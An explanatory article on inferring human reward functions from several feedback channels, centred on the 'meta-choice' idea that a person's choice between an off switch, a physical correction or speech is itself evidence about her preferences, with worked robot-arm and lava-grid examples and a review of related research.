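# The choice of feedback channel as evidence about human preferences

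## What is a feedback channel, and how does a machine learn preferences from feedback?

A feedback channel is a kind of feedback that a person can give to a machine, such as a correction, a stop, a rating or an instruction. Often several channels are open at once. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses the running example of a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table. The arm is tilting the mug so far that the coffee will spill. A person sitting nearby can push the arm until the mug is level. If the robot also has an off switch and understands speech, she can switch it off or tell it to keep the mug upright. She can also do nothing.

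Her choice among these channels may reveal something about what she wants, beyond the content of the push, the press or the words. Whether it does depends on how a machine infers a preference from a push or a press. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies the many kinds of feedback in them along nine dimensions. Two channels, the off switch and the physical correction, are enough to show how the inference works.

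### Scoring behaviour

Robot controllers traditionally treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way while the person is pushing and goes back to its original plan once she lets go, so she has to push again. Losey and colleagues argue that this wastes information. People mostly push a robot because they think it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about how they want the task done.

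In this line of work, the machine uses that evidence to estimate a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how much the person wants it. The function scores a trajectory, which is the full sequence of states and actions in one course of behaviour, such as moving the mug from cabinet to table. Designers often simplify the reward to a weighted sum of the trajectory's features, such as how far the mug tilts and how high it travels above the table. They supply the features but not the weights, which differ from person to person and even from day to day. Learning the person's preferences then means estimating her weights.

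The reward function scores trajectories, but a switch press or a shove is not a trajectory. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, deal with this by treating every piece of feedback as a choice. In their framework, the designer specifies a choice set and a grounding. The choice set contains the options among which the learner assumes the person chose, whether or not anyone showed them to her. The grounding maps each option to the machine behaviour it stands for.

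For the off switch, the choice set has two options, "off" and doing nothing. Doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot would otherwise follow. "Off" stands for the same trajectory up to the press, after which the robot stays still for the rest of the available time. Including the time spent still makes the interrupted journey a complete trajectory, which the reward function can score against the other one. A press therefore counts as a comparison in which the person preferred the robot stopping partway to the robot carrying on.

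Grounding a correction takes more work. The person's push shifts the arm by some amount at one moment, and the choice set contains every shift she could have applied. She presumably did not want the arm to jump sideways for an instant and jump back, so the learner grounds the correction as a whole trajectory. This trajectory stays as close as possible to the original plan while keeping the same start and end and passing through the point to which she pushed the arm. The measure of closeness ties each point on the path to its neighbours, so the path bends smoothly to reach that point. If ξ is the planned trajectory and Δq is the shift, the new trajectory is ξ + A⁻¹Δq, where the matrix A encodes the measure of closeness.

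Both ingredients are assumptions, and the designer can get them wrong. A person who hits the switch may intend to take the mug out of the gripper herself, and a frozen arm describes that intention poorly. The choice set is the riskier assumption, because the learner sees what the person did but has to guess what else she considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping because she never noticed the cheaper, fuller packet in dull wrapping. A learner that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. When they simulated various mismatches between the real and the assumed choice set, the median loss was zero in every class of mismatch, but in the worst cases the learner moved strongly towards the opposite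 of the truth.

### From a choice to a probability

People do not always pick the best option, so the framework needs a model of how often they do. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality: the person chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. If r is a reward function, c an option in the choice set C, and ψ(c) the trajectory that c stands for, then

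P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) ÷ Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The denominator is where the options she passed over enter the calculation.

The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. With two options only the difference in reward counts. Suppose "off" beats carrying on by 2 points. At β = 1 she presses the switch 88% of the time. At β = 0 she presses it half the time whatever the rewards are, and as β grows she approaches a person who never errs. (Some papers write the parameter the other way up, with 0 for perfect rationality.)

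Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula by assuming only that the person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount. Of all the probability distributions that fit this assumption, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, meaning that it assumes nothing further about the person. The derivation does not show that people behave this way. The formula is still the default model of noisy choice in reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward, as *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) notes. It also underlies the standard method of training language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

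Many systems set β to 1 for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, object that some feedback is harder to give than other feedback, so each channel should have its own β, fitted to data. In their simulations, assuming too high a β did much more harm than assuming too low a one. Under the formula, the probability of a person's mistake given her true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, so a learner that assumes too high a β can reject the true reward function for one that makes the mistake look intended. They also ran a study in which seven people demonstrated routes through a grid with slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations, which the controls made hard, but mattered less for the comparisons, where people were already close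 to optimal.

### What one press of the switch is worth

The formula gives the probability of the feedback if the reward function is known. The learner needs the reverse, the probability of a reward function given the feedback, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r).

Here P(r) is the probability the learner assigned to the reward function r before seeing the feedback, and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The learner repeats this step for each new piece of feedback, starting from the previous result.

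In an invented example with the coffee mug, the learner considers just two reward functions. The person minds spills a good deal under one, and only wants the mug on the table under the other.

| Trajectory | Reward if she minds spills | Reward if only arrival counts |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path: the mug arrives, coffee spills | −3 | 0 |
| "Off": the arm stops halfway, no spill | −1 | −1 |
| Corrected path: the mug arrives level | 0 | 0 |

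She presses the switch. With β = 1, a person who minds spills presses it with probability 0.88, because stopping is 2 points better for her than carrying on. A person who cares only about arrival presses it with probability 0.27, because stopping is 1 point worse for her. The likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, is 0.88/0.27, or about 3.3. If the learner began at even odds, it now gives a probability of 77% to the hypothesis that she minds spills.

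When β = 0, the person presses at random and is equally likely to press under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the press provides no evidence. At β = 3, the same press has a ratio of about 21, and the 77% rises to 95%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on β, which the designer usually has to assume.

This way of reading the off switch goes back to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which analyzes when a machine has a reason to leave its own off switch working. In the game, a robot proposes an action, and a person either allows it or switches the robot off. A rational person presses the switch exactly when the action is bad for her, so her choice reveals whether the action is good or bad for her. A robot that aims to benefit her but is unsure what she wants does better by leaving her that choice. The paper contrasts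 the press with a lightning strike, which also shuts the robot down but doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

### Adding up several pieces of feedback

Now let the same person, on a separate run with the same tilted path, push the arm until the mug is level. The full calculation for a correction compares her push with every other push she could have given. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use a simpler version with only two trajectories, the corrected path and the original one, and it will do here. If she minds spills, the corrected path is 3 points better and the probability of the correction is 0.95. If only arrival counts, the two paths are equally good and the probability is 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 1.9. (Even odds look generous for someone with nothing to gain from pushing, since pushing takes effort.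 Losey and colleagues add a penalty for effort to their model of the person.)

To combine the press and the push, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r).

Each factor is a Boltzmann formula with its own choice set, grounding and β. This shared form is the framework's appeal, because it puts the evidence from a stop and a shove on the same scale. In the example, the likelihood ratios multiply, 3.3 × 1.9 ≈ 6.2, and the probability that she minds spills rises from 77% to 86%.

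The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, meaning that once the reward function is fixed, knowing one piece doesn't help predict another. Jeon and colleagues consider this assumption natural when the designer controls the channel, for instance by asking first for demonstrations and later for comparisons, so that the person considers only one kind of feedback at a time. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) still makes this assumption for a system that learns from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together.

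Treating pieces of feedback as independent can fail badly even within a single channel. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carried a bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table. Nine participants had to redirect the arms without squeezing or stretching the bag, but could push only one arm at a time. The first push therefore deformed the bag a little, and the second restored its shape. Taken alone, the first push is evidence that the person does not care about the bag. A learner that treated the corrections as independent picked the right reward function out of three candidates 31% of the time, no better than guessing, while one that considered the whole sequence was right 82% of the time. The participants were behaving sensibly, and the error came entirely from the independence assumption. The sample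 was small and no single push could complete the task, so the size of the gap is not typical of corrections in general.

A literal learner uses only the content of each piece of feedback and ignores which channel the person chose. Jeon and colleagues call it "naive". It also misses other information. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, points out that people also convey something by when they step in, and that existing methods make too little use of what the robot was doing beforehand.

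In the coffee example, the literal learner assigns the press on the switch a likelihood ratio of 3.3 whether or not the person could have pushed the arm instead, because its choice set for the press contains only "off" and doing nothing. Yet by the table's figures, a person who minds spills should have preferred to push, which would have brought her the coffee at a reward of 0, while stopping the arm leaves her at −1. If she used the switch anyway, she may have been unable to reach the arm, or she may dislike something about the corrected path that neither reward function includes. The product of likelihoods has no factor for why she used that channel. Jeon and colleagues proposed adding one, which they called meta-choice.

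## How does the choice of channel become evidence?

Suppose someone switches off a robot in the middle of a job. If the switch was her only control, the press shows that she preferred a motionless robot to whatever it was about to do. If she could also have pushed the arm onto a different path, the same press carries more information, because she passed over every path she could have pushed it onto. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the independence assumption fails when several channels are open at once. What a person does with one control then depends on what the other controls would have let her do.

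The literal learner's calculation leaves out the probability that someone with her preferences would use the switch at all. This omission does harm only if people with different preferences choose different channels. If the designer decides which channel is open, or she uses whichever is nearest, the probability is the same under every reward function and can safely be left out.

There is some reason to expect that they do. In the dissertation *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022), who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, gives the example of a robot about to do something disastrous. A person may turn that robot off immediately because that is the surest safeguard, but may try to correct a robot whose mistake is less serious. The argument covers only deliberate communication. A robot can also learn from an untrodden carpet that people avoid walking on it, but those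 people weren't choosing a way to give the robot feedback.

According to Milli, the idea came up while the group was developing the framework. If every piece of feedback is a choice from a set of options, and a person has several kinds of feedback available, then picking the kind is also such a choice. The idea became more prominent during peer review. The manuscript that Jeon and colleagues sent to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020 had no experimental section. One reviewer objected that the formalism had revealed no new method, whereas the best formalisms work like a periodic table, where a good layout reveals something new. In their reply, Jeon and colleagues presented meta-choice as something new that the framework had revealed, and included simulated experiments with it, which the final paper reports in an appendix. The reviewer then recommended acceptance, and the meta-review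 called the model "a sufficiently novel and useful insight".

### Choosing a channel, then using it

In Jeon and colleagues' model, the person first picks a channel, such as the switch or a correction, and then picks an option within it, such as a particular push. Each channel i has its own choice set Cᵢ, grounding ψᵢ and reliability βᵢ. The choice within the channel follows the Boltzmann formula from the previous section.

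The choice of channel follows the same formula, with the channels themselves as the options. The formula needs a reward for every option, though, and a channel has no single trajectory to score. Someone who goes for the switch may press it or think better of it, and someone who takes hold of the arm may push it in many ways. The model therefore grounds a channel in all the trajectories she might produce with it, each with its probability:

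P(ξ | r, Cᵢ) = Σ P(c | r, Cᵢ),

where the sum runs over the options c in Cᵢ that lead to the trajectory ξ. If two different pushes result in the same path, their probabilities add up. The value of the channel, written V here, is the average reward of these trajectories:

Vᵢ(r) = Σ P(c | r, Cᵢ) · r(ψᵢ(c)),

with the sum over every option in Cᵢ. A channel is thus worth as much as what she would go on to do with it. The probability that she picks channel i is

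P(Cᵢ | r) = exp(β₀ · Vᵢ(r)) ÷ Σ exp(β₀ · Vⱼ(r)),

where the sum runs over every channel j that is open to her. Putting the two choices together gives the full likelihood of a piece of feedback c:

P(c | r) = Σ P(c | r, Cᵢ) · P(Cᵢ | r).

This last sum runs over the channels because the same act could belong to more than one. A press belongs only to the switch, so its sum has one term, the literal learner's likelihood times the probability of choosing the switch.

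The number β₀, which the paper calls metarationality, describes how reliably she picks the best channel. At β₀ = 0, she picks each of the n channels with probability 1/n, regardless of what she wants. The new factor is then the same under every reward function, so it cancels out and leaves the literal learner's answer. As β₀ grows, she gets closer to always picking the channel with the highest value.

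Keeping β₀ separate from the βs within the channels lets the model represent two different failings. One person may know that a correction is the right response but push a heavy, awkward arm badly. Another may use any control skilfully but choose whichever one she happens to think of.

The learner has more to compute than before. The grounding of a press or a push is the same for everyone, but the value of a channel depends on r, because people with different preferences would use the same channel differently. For every candidate reward function, the learner therefore has to work out what the person would have done with the channels she didn't use. It also has to assume that she considers how clumsily she is likely to push before deciding whether to push, because Vᵢ averages over her likely mistakes. The basic model leaves out the effort of using a channel, although adding it is suggested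 in a footnote of the paper.

### A press of the switch in front of the lava

The experiments in the 2020 paper use a grid where a robot must reach a goal and lava covers some of the tiles. With a smaller grid and invented numbers, we can do the whole calculation by hand.

The robot is about to reach the goal by crossing three lava tiles. The person can switch it off, which stops it before the lava, or correct it so that it reaches the goal over either one lava tile or two. The learner considers two hypotheses about her. Under hypothesis A, reaching the goal is worth 1 and each lava tile is worth −2, so she cares mostly about the lava. Under hypothesis B, the goal is worth 2 and each tile is worth −1, so she cares mostly about the goal. The learner starts by giving the two hypotheses equal probability, and every β is 1.

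| What she does | What the robot does | Reward under A | Reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reaches the goal over three tiles | 1 − 6 = −5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Presses "off" | Stops before the lava | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the better correction | Reaches the goal over one tile | 1 − 2 = −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Gives the worse correction | Reaches the goal over two tiles | 1 − 4 = −3 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

She presses "off". The literal learner compares the press only with doing nothing, the same two options that Larian and colleagues still give the emergency stop in 2026:

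- Under A: exp(0) ÷ (exp(0) + exp(−5)) = 1 ÷ 1.007 = 0.993.
- Under B: exp(0) ÷ (exp(0) + exp(−1)) = 1 ÷ 1.368 = 0.731.

The likelihood ratio is 0.993/0.731, or about 1.36 in favour of A, so the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.58. The evidence is weak because stopping is better than crossing three lava tiles under both hypotheses. A higher β for the switch would weaken it further. If the switch were her only control, a person who never erred would press it under either hypothesis, and the ratio would be 1.

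The corrections are where A and B part ways. To bring them in, the learner first needs the probability of each correction, should she decide to give one. Under A the better correction leads by 2 points, so she would choose it with probability 0.881. Under B it leads by 1 point, and the probability is 0.731. The values of the two channels follow:

| Channel | Value under A | Value under B |
|---|---|---|
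| Switch | 0.993 × 0 + 0.0067 × (−5) = −0.033 | 0.731 × 0 + 0.269 × (−1) = −0.269 |
| Corrections | 0.881 × (−1) + 0.119 × (−3) = −1.238 | 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × 0 = 0.731 |

The switch is the better channel under A, by about 1.2 points. Under B the corrections are better, by exactly 1 point. (The value of the switch is slightly below 0 in both columns because the model allows for her going to the switch and then failing to press it.) With β₀ = 1, the probability that she picks the switch is:

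- Under A: exp(−0.033) ÷ (exp(−0.033) + exp(−1.238)) = 0.967 ÷ 1.257 = 0.769.
- Under B: exp(−0.269) ÷ (exp(−0.269) + exp(0.731)) = 0.764 ÷ 2.841 = 0.269.

Her choice of channel, leaving the arm alone, therefore contributes a factor of 0.769/0.269, or about 2.86. This is most of the evidence, since the press itself contributes a factor of only 1.36. Multiplying the two gives a likelihood ratio of 3.89, which raises the probability of A to 0.80.

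All of this depends on β₀. Everything else in the next table stays the same.

| β₀ | Factor from the choice of channel | Probability of A after the press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 2.86 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 7.70 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 149 | 0.995 |

The factor has no upper limit. If the learner assumes that she nearly always picks the best channel, it becomes almost certain of what she wants after a single press, even if its value of β₀ is wrong.

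Clumsiness matters much less in this example. Suppose she steers so badly that she is equally likely to end up giving either correction (β = 0 for that channel). Corrections become less attractive under both hypotheses, so the probability that she chooses the switch rises to 0.88 under A and 0.32 under B. The factor falls only slightly, from 2.86 to 2.77.

### A correction when the switch was there

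If she gives the better correction, the robot reaches the goal over one lava tile. The literal learner compares this correction only with the other one. Its probability is 0.881 under A and 0.731 under B, a ratio of 1.20 in favour of A, so the learner ends with a probability of 0.55 for A, the hypothesis that she cares mostly about the lava.

That conclusion gives no information about the goal. Both corrections end there, so the goal's value cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the penalty for the extra tile. Jeon and colleagues point out the same limitation in another grid, where a robot has to get around a rug and every available correction reaches the goal.

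The switch provides the missing comparison because it is the only control that keeps the robot from arriving. The probability that she corrects the robot instead of using the switch is 1 − 0.769 = 0.231 under A and 0.731 under B, which favours B by about 3.2 to 1. Combined with the 1.20 in favour of A, this leaves a ratio of 2.6 in favour of B, so B is now the more probable hypothesis, at 0.72. Someone who minded the lava as much as A supposes would have had little reason to send the robot over even one tile of it when stopping it carried no penalty.

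In the coffee example from the previous section, the literal learner took a press of the switch as evidence, at 3.3 to 1, that the person minds spills. Suppose she could also have pushed the arm, choosing between the level path and the original one. With β₀ = 1, a person who minds spills chooses the switch with probability 0.25, because pushing would have brought her a full mug. A person who only wants the mug to arrive chooses it with probability 0.43. The choice of channel is therefore evidence against her minding spills, by a factor of 0.58. It lowers the overall ratio from 3.3 to 1.9, and the probability that she minds from 77% to 65%.

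An available correction can make a press stronger or weaker evidence that she objects to what the robot was doing. The press was stronger evidence in front of the lava, where every correction was bad for the person with the strongest objection, and weaker evidence at the cabinet, where the correction was what such a person needed. A rule of thumb such as "a stop means a serious problem" can't replace the calculation, because the strength of the evidence depends on what the other controls could have achieved.

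### Which channels belong on the list?

In these examples, the learner's model correctly included both channels she considered. The denominator of the channel formula covers the channels the person had in mind, which may differ from the ones the designer built. If the learner's model includes only one channel, that channel has probability 1 under every hypothesis, so the result is the same as the literal reading. For the correction above, a designer who forgets the switch gets a probability of 0.55 for A, whereas the full list gives 0.72 for B.

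A partly complete list can also mislead. We can use the same press in front of the lava to compare A with a new hypothesis, C, under which each tile still costs 2 but the goal is worth −1 because the person has decided that the robot should not go there at all. With the switch and the corrections on the list, the press barely separates the two hypotheses, and a learner that starts from even odds ends at 0.56 for C.

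But suppose she could also have told the robot to take a longer route that avoids the lava, with no extra penalty. Under A, this instruction is worth 1 and is her best option. Under C, it is worth −1, and stopping the robot is still better. Once the learner includes speech in its list of her options, the probability that she presses the switch falls from 0.77 to 0.24 under A, but only from 0.96 to 0.71 under C. If she presses it, the learner now assigns C a probability of 0.75. A learner without speech on its list would have missed most of the evidence that the destination was the problem. It would also have missed that a person with preferences A would seldom have pressed the switch, which is a warning sign about A.

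Listing a channel she did not have causes the opposite error. If the arm was out of her reach, or she didn't know it would yield to a push, then the switch was her only control, and the press supports a probability of 0.58 for A. A learner that assumes she could have corrected the robot arrives at 0.80, but only because it wrongly infers that she chose not to.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure of a person's choice set should lean towards a large one. Their simulations used demonstrations in small grids where reaching the goal was worth 2. A learner that assumed too many options did very slightly better on average than one with the correct set, provided the person's best option was actually available to her. When that option existed only in the learner's assumptions, the average loss was 0.23. When the learner had also missed some of the options she did have, the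 average loss was 2.06 and the worst was 24.7.

The proviso fails when the arm is out of reach and hypothesis B is true. The person's best choice would then be the better correction, but she can't give it, though the learner believes she can. She presses the switch because stopping is still better than crossing three tiles, and the learner takes this as strong evidence for A. A long list of channels is therefore a safe default only if the person could have used every channel on it.

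Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, add a new channel by letting a person correct the scene around a robot as well as the robot itself. In extended reality, she can drag the arm away from a laptop, or leave the robot's motion as it is and move the laptop. Dragging the arm also changes its posture and its distance from the table edge, so the learner may infer the wrong preference, while moving the laptop changes nothing else. Someone who drags the arm when she could have moved the laptop may therefore care about the motion itself, but this assumes that she considered moving the laptop. Ngui and colleagues learn from both kinds of correction and leave the question of how people choose between them to a future user study.

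Even a designer who knows every control has to decide how to group them. The designer could drop the two stages and put all the options on one list: nothing, "off" and the two corrections. This works tolerably well in the lava example, where the likelihood ratio for the press becomes 3.57 instead of 3.89. But a person can push an arm in any number of barely different ways, and the ratio depends on how many of them the list counts separately. If the list contains each of the two corrections ten times, the ratio roughly doubles to 7.44, although the situation has not changed.

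People do not behave as the single list predicts. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people online to choose a route around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same two routes plus two more on the right that were similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann formula predicted that only 23% would go left, but 41% did. The second group had just 37 people, and they were choosing routes rather than channels, but the result fits the common-sense view that adding near-copies of an option does not make people much more likely to choose that kind of option.

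Ben-Akiva and McFadden introduced a remedy for this problem, the nested logit rule, in the 1970s. *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* describes it as a way to stop similar alternatives from inflating one another's probability. Under that rule, a person narrows down the alternatives one attribute at a time instead of weighing them all at once. The two stages of meta-choice have the same structure and give similar protection. If each correction appears ten times, the average reward of correcting the robot doesn't change, so the factor from the choice of channel stays at 2.86.

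The protection does not extend to the list of channels. If the robot also obeys a spoken "stop" and the designer lists it as a separate channel with the same effect as the switch, the factor for pressing the switch falls from 2.86 to 2.05. If the designer instead treats pushes from the left and pushes from the right as two channels, each offering the same two paths, the factor rises to 4.02. The division into channels is an input to the model of Jeon and colleagues, so the designer must choose it before the learner can infer anything from the press.

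## What did the tests of the idea show, and who has built on it?

Jeon and colleagues tested meta-choice only in simulation. One experiment compared a literal learner with one that models the choice of channel. The other gave the learner a wrong value of β₀.

### Two layouts of lava

In the lava grid, the learner has to estimate the reward function's two weights, one for the goal and one for the lava. A simulated person can switch the robot off or correct it. The program generates her behaviour from the meta-choice formula itself.

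Jeon and colleagues varied the type of learner, the value of β₀ and the position of the lava. In one layout every correction leads through lava, so switching the robot off is the best response, while in the other a correction is best. They scored each learner by its regret, which is how much reward the robot loses, under the person's true reward function, by acting on the learned one. They measured regret in grids that the learner had not seen, where mistakes about the goal or the lava are more likely to show.

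The learner that modelled the choice of channel did better in both layouts. When the person switched the robot off, this learner became more confident that lava is bad. When she corrected the robot, it learned that the goal matters to her. The two learners had the same regret at β₀ = 0, and the gap widened as β₀ rose.

The direction of this result was largely predictable. The better learner used the same formula that had generated the feedback, with the same β₀, while the literal learner's formula was missing a factor. A learner with a correct model should do better, on average, when it uses more of the evidence. The experiment does show that the extra evidence can be strong enough to improve behaviour in new surroundings, and that both corrections and stops can provide it. It can't show that real people choose channels this way, because the simulated people were programmed to do so.

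### When the learner has the wrong β₀

Outside a simulation, the learner doesn't know how reliably a person picks the best channel. Jeon and colleagues therefore set the simulated person's β₀ at 0, 2.5, 5 and 7.5 in turn, and let the learner assume values from 0 to 10. They averaged the results over 50 randomly sampled reward functions.

One of their two measures was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another. Here P is the belief that the learner would hold if it knew the person's β₀, and Q is the belief it actually holds:

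D = Σ P(r) · ln(P(r) ÷ Q(r)),

where the sum runs over the reward functions r. The divergence is 0 when the two beliefs agree. It becomes large when the learner almost rules out a reward function that deserves a substantial probability.

The divergence was large when the person chose her channel at random and the learner assumed that she chose it by reward. It was very low when her β₀ was 2.5 or more, even if the learner assumed the wrong value for it. Expected regret, the other measure, followed the same pattern.

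The lava example from the previous section helps to explain this. The person presses the switch when she could have corrected the robot. A learner that assumes β₀ = 5 then gives a probability of 0.995 to hypothesis A, that she cares mostly about the lava. How wrong that is depends on how she really chooses:

| Her true β₀ | Correct probability of A | KL divergence, learner assumes β₀ = 5 | KL divergence, literal learner |
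|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 1.57 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 2.5 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Jeon and colleagues call values such as 2.5 a moderate level of metarationality, but in this example a person with β₀ = 2.5 is quite reliable. She picks the better channel 95% of the time if A is true and 92% of the time if she cares mostly about the goal (hypothesis B). Someone with β₀ = 0.5 picks the better channel a little under two thirds of the time. For her, the literal reading is almost harmless, while assuming β₀ = 5 does nearly two thirds as much damage as it does for a person who chooses at random. The experiment simulated no one with β₀ between 0 and 2.5, though many real people may fall in that range. The percentages would also differ in another task, because β₀ multiplies the rewards and its effect therefore depends on their scale.

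### Why the right β₀ can give more regret than a wrong one

Expected regret was not always lowest when the learner assumed the person's actual β₀. Jeon and colleagues explain that the person's β₀ determines how often she gives each kind of feedback. The assumed value that minimises regret therefore depends on her β₀ but need not equal it.

Their definition of regret suggests a more specific reason. They average the regret over the learner's belief, as if the robot drew a reward function at random from that belief and then acted on it. Such a robot can do better when the learner is overconfident. Suppose the person's β₀ is 1 and she presses the switch, so the correct probability of A is 0.80. A robot that draws from this belief acts on the wrong hypothesis about a third of the time, because it sometimes draws B when A is true or A when B is true. If the learner wrongly assumes β₀ = 5, the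 robot nearly always acts on A and is wrong only about a fifth of the time.

A robot that chose the behaviour with the highest average reward under its belief would gain nothing from this overconfidence and could lose a lot. If wrongly acting on A were ten times as bad as wrongly acting on B, a robot that gave A a probability of 0.80 should act on B, but one that gave A a probability of 0.995 would act on A. Low regret in these simulations is therefore not a good reason to set β₀ too high.

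Jeon and colleagues recommend using the meta-choice assumption if the person is good at choosing channels and dropping it if she is poor at it. They don't say how a learner would find out how well she chooses.

A habitual choice of channel can mislead the learner more than a random one. A person who always uses the switch because it is closest to her hand chooses neither at random nor by reward, and no value of β₀ describes her. If the learner assumes β₀ = 1 in the lava example, the choice of channel multiplies the odds in favour of A by 2.86 for each press, and the odds in favour of B by about 3.2 for each correction. The errors from a random chooser therefore partly cancel over several runs, while those from the habitual user of the switch all favour A. After five presses, her choice of channel alone favours A by about 190 to 1, even though it depends only on where the switch is.

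### What the reviewers objected to

One of the four NeurIPS reviewers of Jeon and colleagues wrote that the lack of experiments was arguably unavoidable for a framework, but that the paper could at least have shown a simple agent learning from each kind of feedback in turn. The reviewer also noted that the manuscript left out existing experiments on how people prefer to teach machines.

Another reviewer asked how well the Boltzmann formula fits people's actual choices, since all the inferences depend on it, and how much a wrong β would matter. This reviewer also suggested an experiment in which people choose which type of feedback to give, to see how well the framework reflects their choices. The experiment would have tested meta-choice directly, but the published paper leaves it to future work. The paper's open questions include which types of feedback people prefer and how well they can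 reason about which type to give.

In reply to the doubts about rationality, Jeon, Milli and Dragan conceded that the Boltzmann assumption is wrong, at least when applied naively. They argued that people who look irrational may be rational under different assumptions, for instance if they plan over a shorter horizon, and that the same framework could use a better model of people. They also said a learner might detect a wrong assumption when no reward function explains a person's choice well enough.

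This safeguard is weak for the choice of channel, because it catches only behaviour that is improbable under every reward function the learner considers. In the lava example with β₀ = 1, a person with preferences A goes to the switch and presses it with probability 0.76. The habitual user of the switch therefore looks like an ordinary person with preferences A, so the check would not flag her behaviour.

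A third reviewer objected that the framework ignores the effort of giving feedback. For example, driving is easy to demonstrate, whereas flying a helicopter is easier to judge than to do. The reply was that a learner deciding which feedback to request could weigh the information it would gain against the effort required of the user, or keep that effort within a limit. This answers the reviewer's objection, which was about a learner that selects the channel, but it doesn't address how effort affects what a person's own choice of channel implies about their preferences.

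Suppose that in the lava example pushing the arm takes 1 point of effort and pressing the switch takes none. She uses the switch with probability 0.90 under A and 0.50 under B, so the factor from the choice of channel falls from 2.86 to 1.80, and the probability of A after a press falls from 0.80 to 0.71. A learner that ignores effort treats part of her reluctance to push as a dislike of lava. Jeon and colleagues remark in their footnote on effort that effort is especially interesting for the choice of channel, but every channel is equally easy for their simulated people.

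### What later work took from the paper

Researchers have taken up the wider framework, but they have made much less use of meta-choice.

Several of them have studied the reverse situation, in which the learner chooses the channel, so the choice provides no evidence about what the person wants. Jeon and colleagues had already simulated this with demonstrations and comparisons in eight grids. Demonstrations were the better request early on, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best request also depends on β. Demonstrations provide the most information when the person is highly reliable, but comparisons gain an advantage when she is less reliable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also treats the adaptive choice of feedback type as a decision for the learner.

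Other systems learn from several channels without modelling how anyone chose among them. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trained a robot arm's reward model on all three kinds of feedback in the title. According to Baur and colleagues, Mehta and Losey's method adds up a separate error term for each kind of feedback, and design choices such as sampling rates determine how much each term counts.

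Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and descriptions of good and bad situations, in ten environments. They trained a separate reward model on each kind and averaged the models' predictions. The averaged predictions did as well as the model trained on the best single kind in one simulated running task, but no better than a typical single model in a walking task. Every dataset had 10,000 items, so the amount of each kind of feedback reflected the experiment's design and not anyone's preferences.

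Baur and colleagues went further in *MAVRL* by inferring one reward function from all the feedback jointly. Their independence assumption is reasonable for their data, because they decided in advance how much of each kind of feedback to simulate. In the small grids, the learner received 1 demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. If a person had freely chosen which kinds to give, those proportions could be evidence about their preferences. The training method would not use that evidence, because its objective is designed not to depend on the order or frequency in which the kinds of feedback arrive. Baur and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it is one for combining ready-made datasets.

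They also tested learners with a wrong model of how people give feedback. In two of the grids, a wrong model of comparisons, ratings or stops reduced the combined learner's performance by at most 10%, because the other channels compensated. When the models of all four channels were wrong at once, the learner kept only 43% to 50% of its performance. A wrong assumption about how people choose channels might be closer to having all four models wrong, since it would distort how the learner interprets every piece of feedback.

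In the system of Larian and colleagues, a teaching algorithm is given the true reward function and selects feedback to convey it to a learner. It picks a set of training environments, then picks the feedback within them that rules out the most wrong reward functions. On 6-by-6 grids, the learner reached zero regret in environments it had not seen, while randomly selected feedback left substantial regret. The learner infers nothing from which channels the algorithm selects, and the algorithm's selection rule differs from the one in the meta-choice formula. The algorithm selects a channel for what the learner will find out, whereas Jeon and colleagues assume that a person selects it for what the robot will do.

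People may sometimes choose feedback types the way the algorithm does. Larian and colleagues compared feedback types using five pieces of each, and found that demonstrations narrowed down the reward function most and stops least. A person who mainly wanted to teach the robot might therefore rarely use the switch, regardless of what she thought of the lava. A learner that applied the meta-choice formula would still treat her preference for other channels as evidence about the goal.

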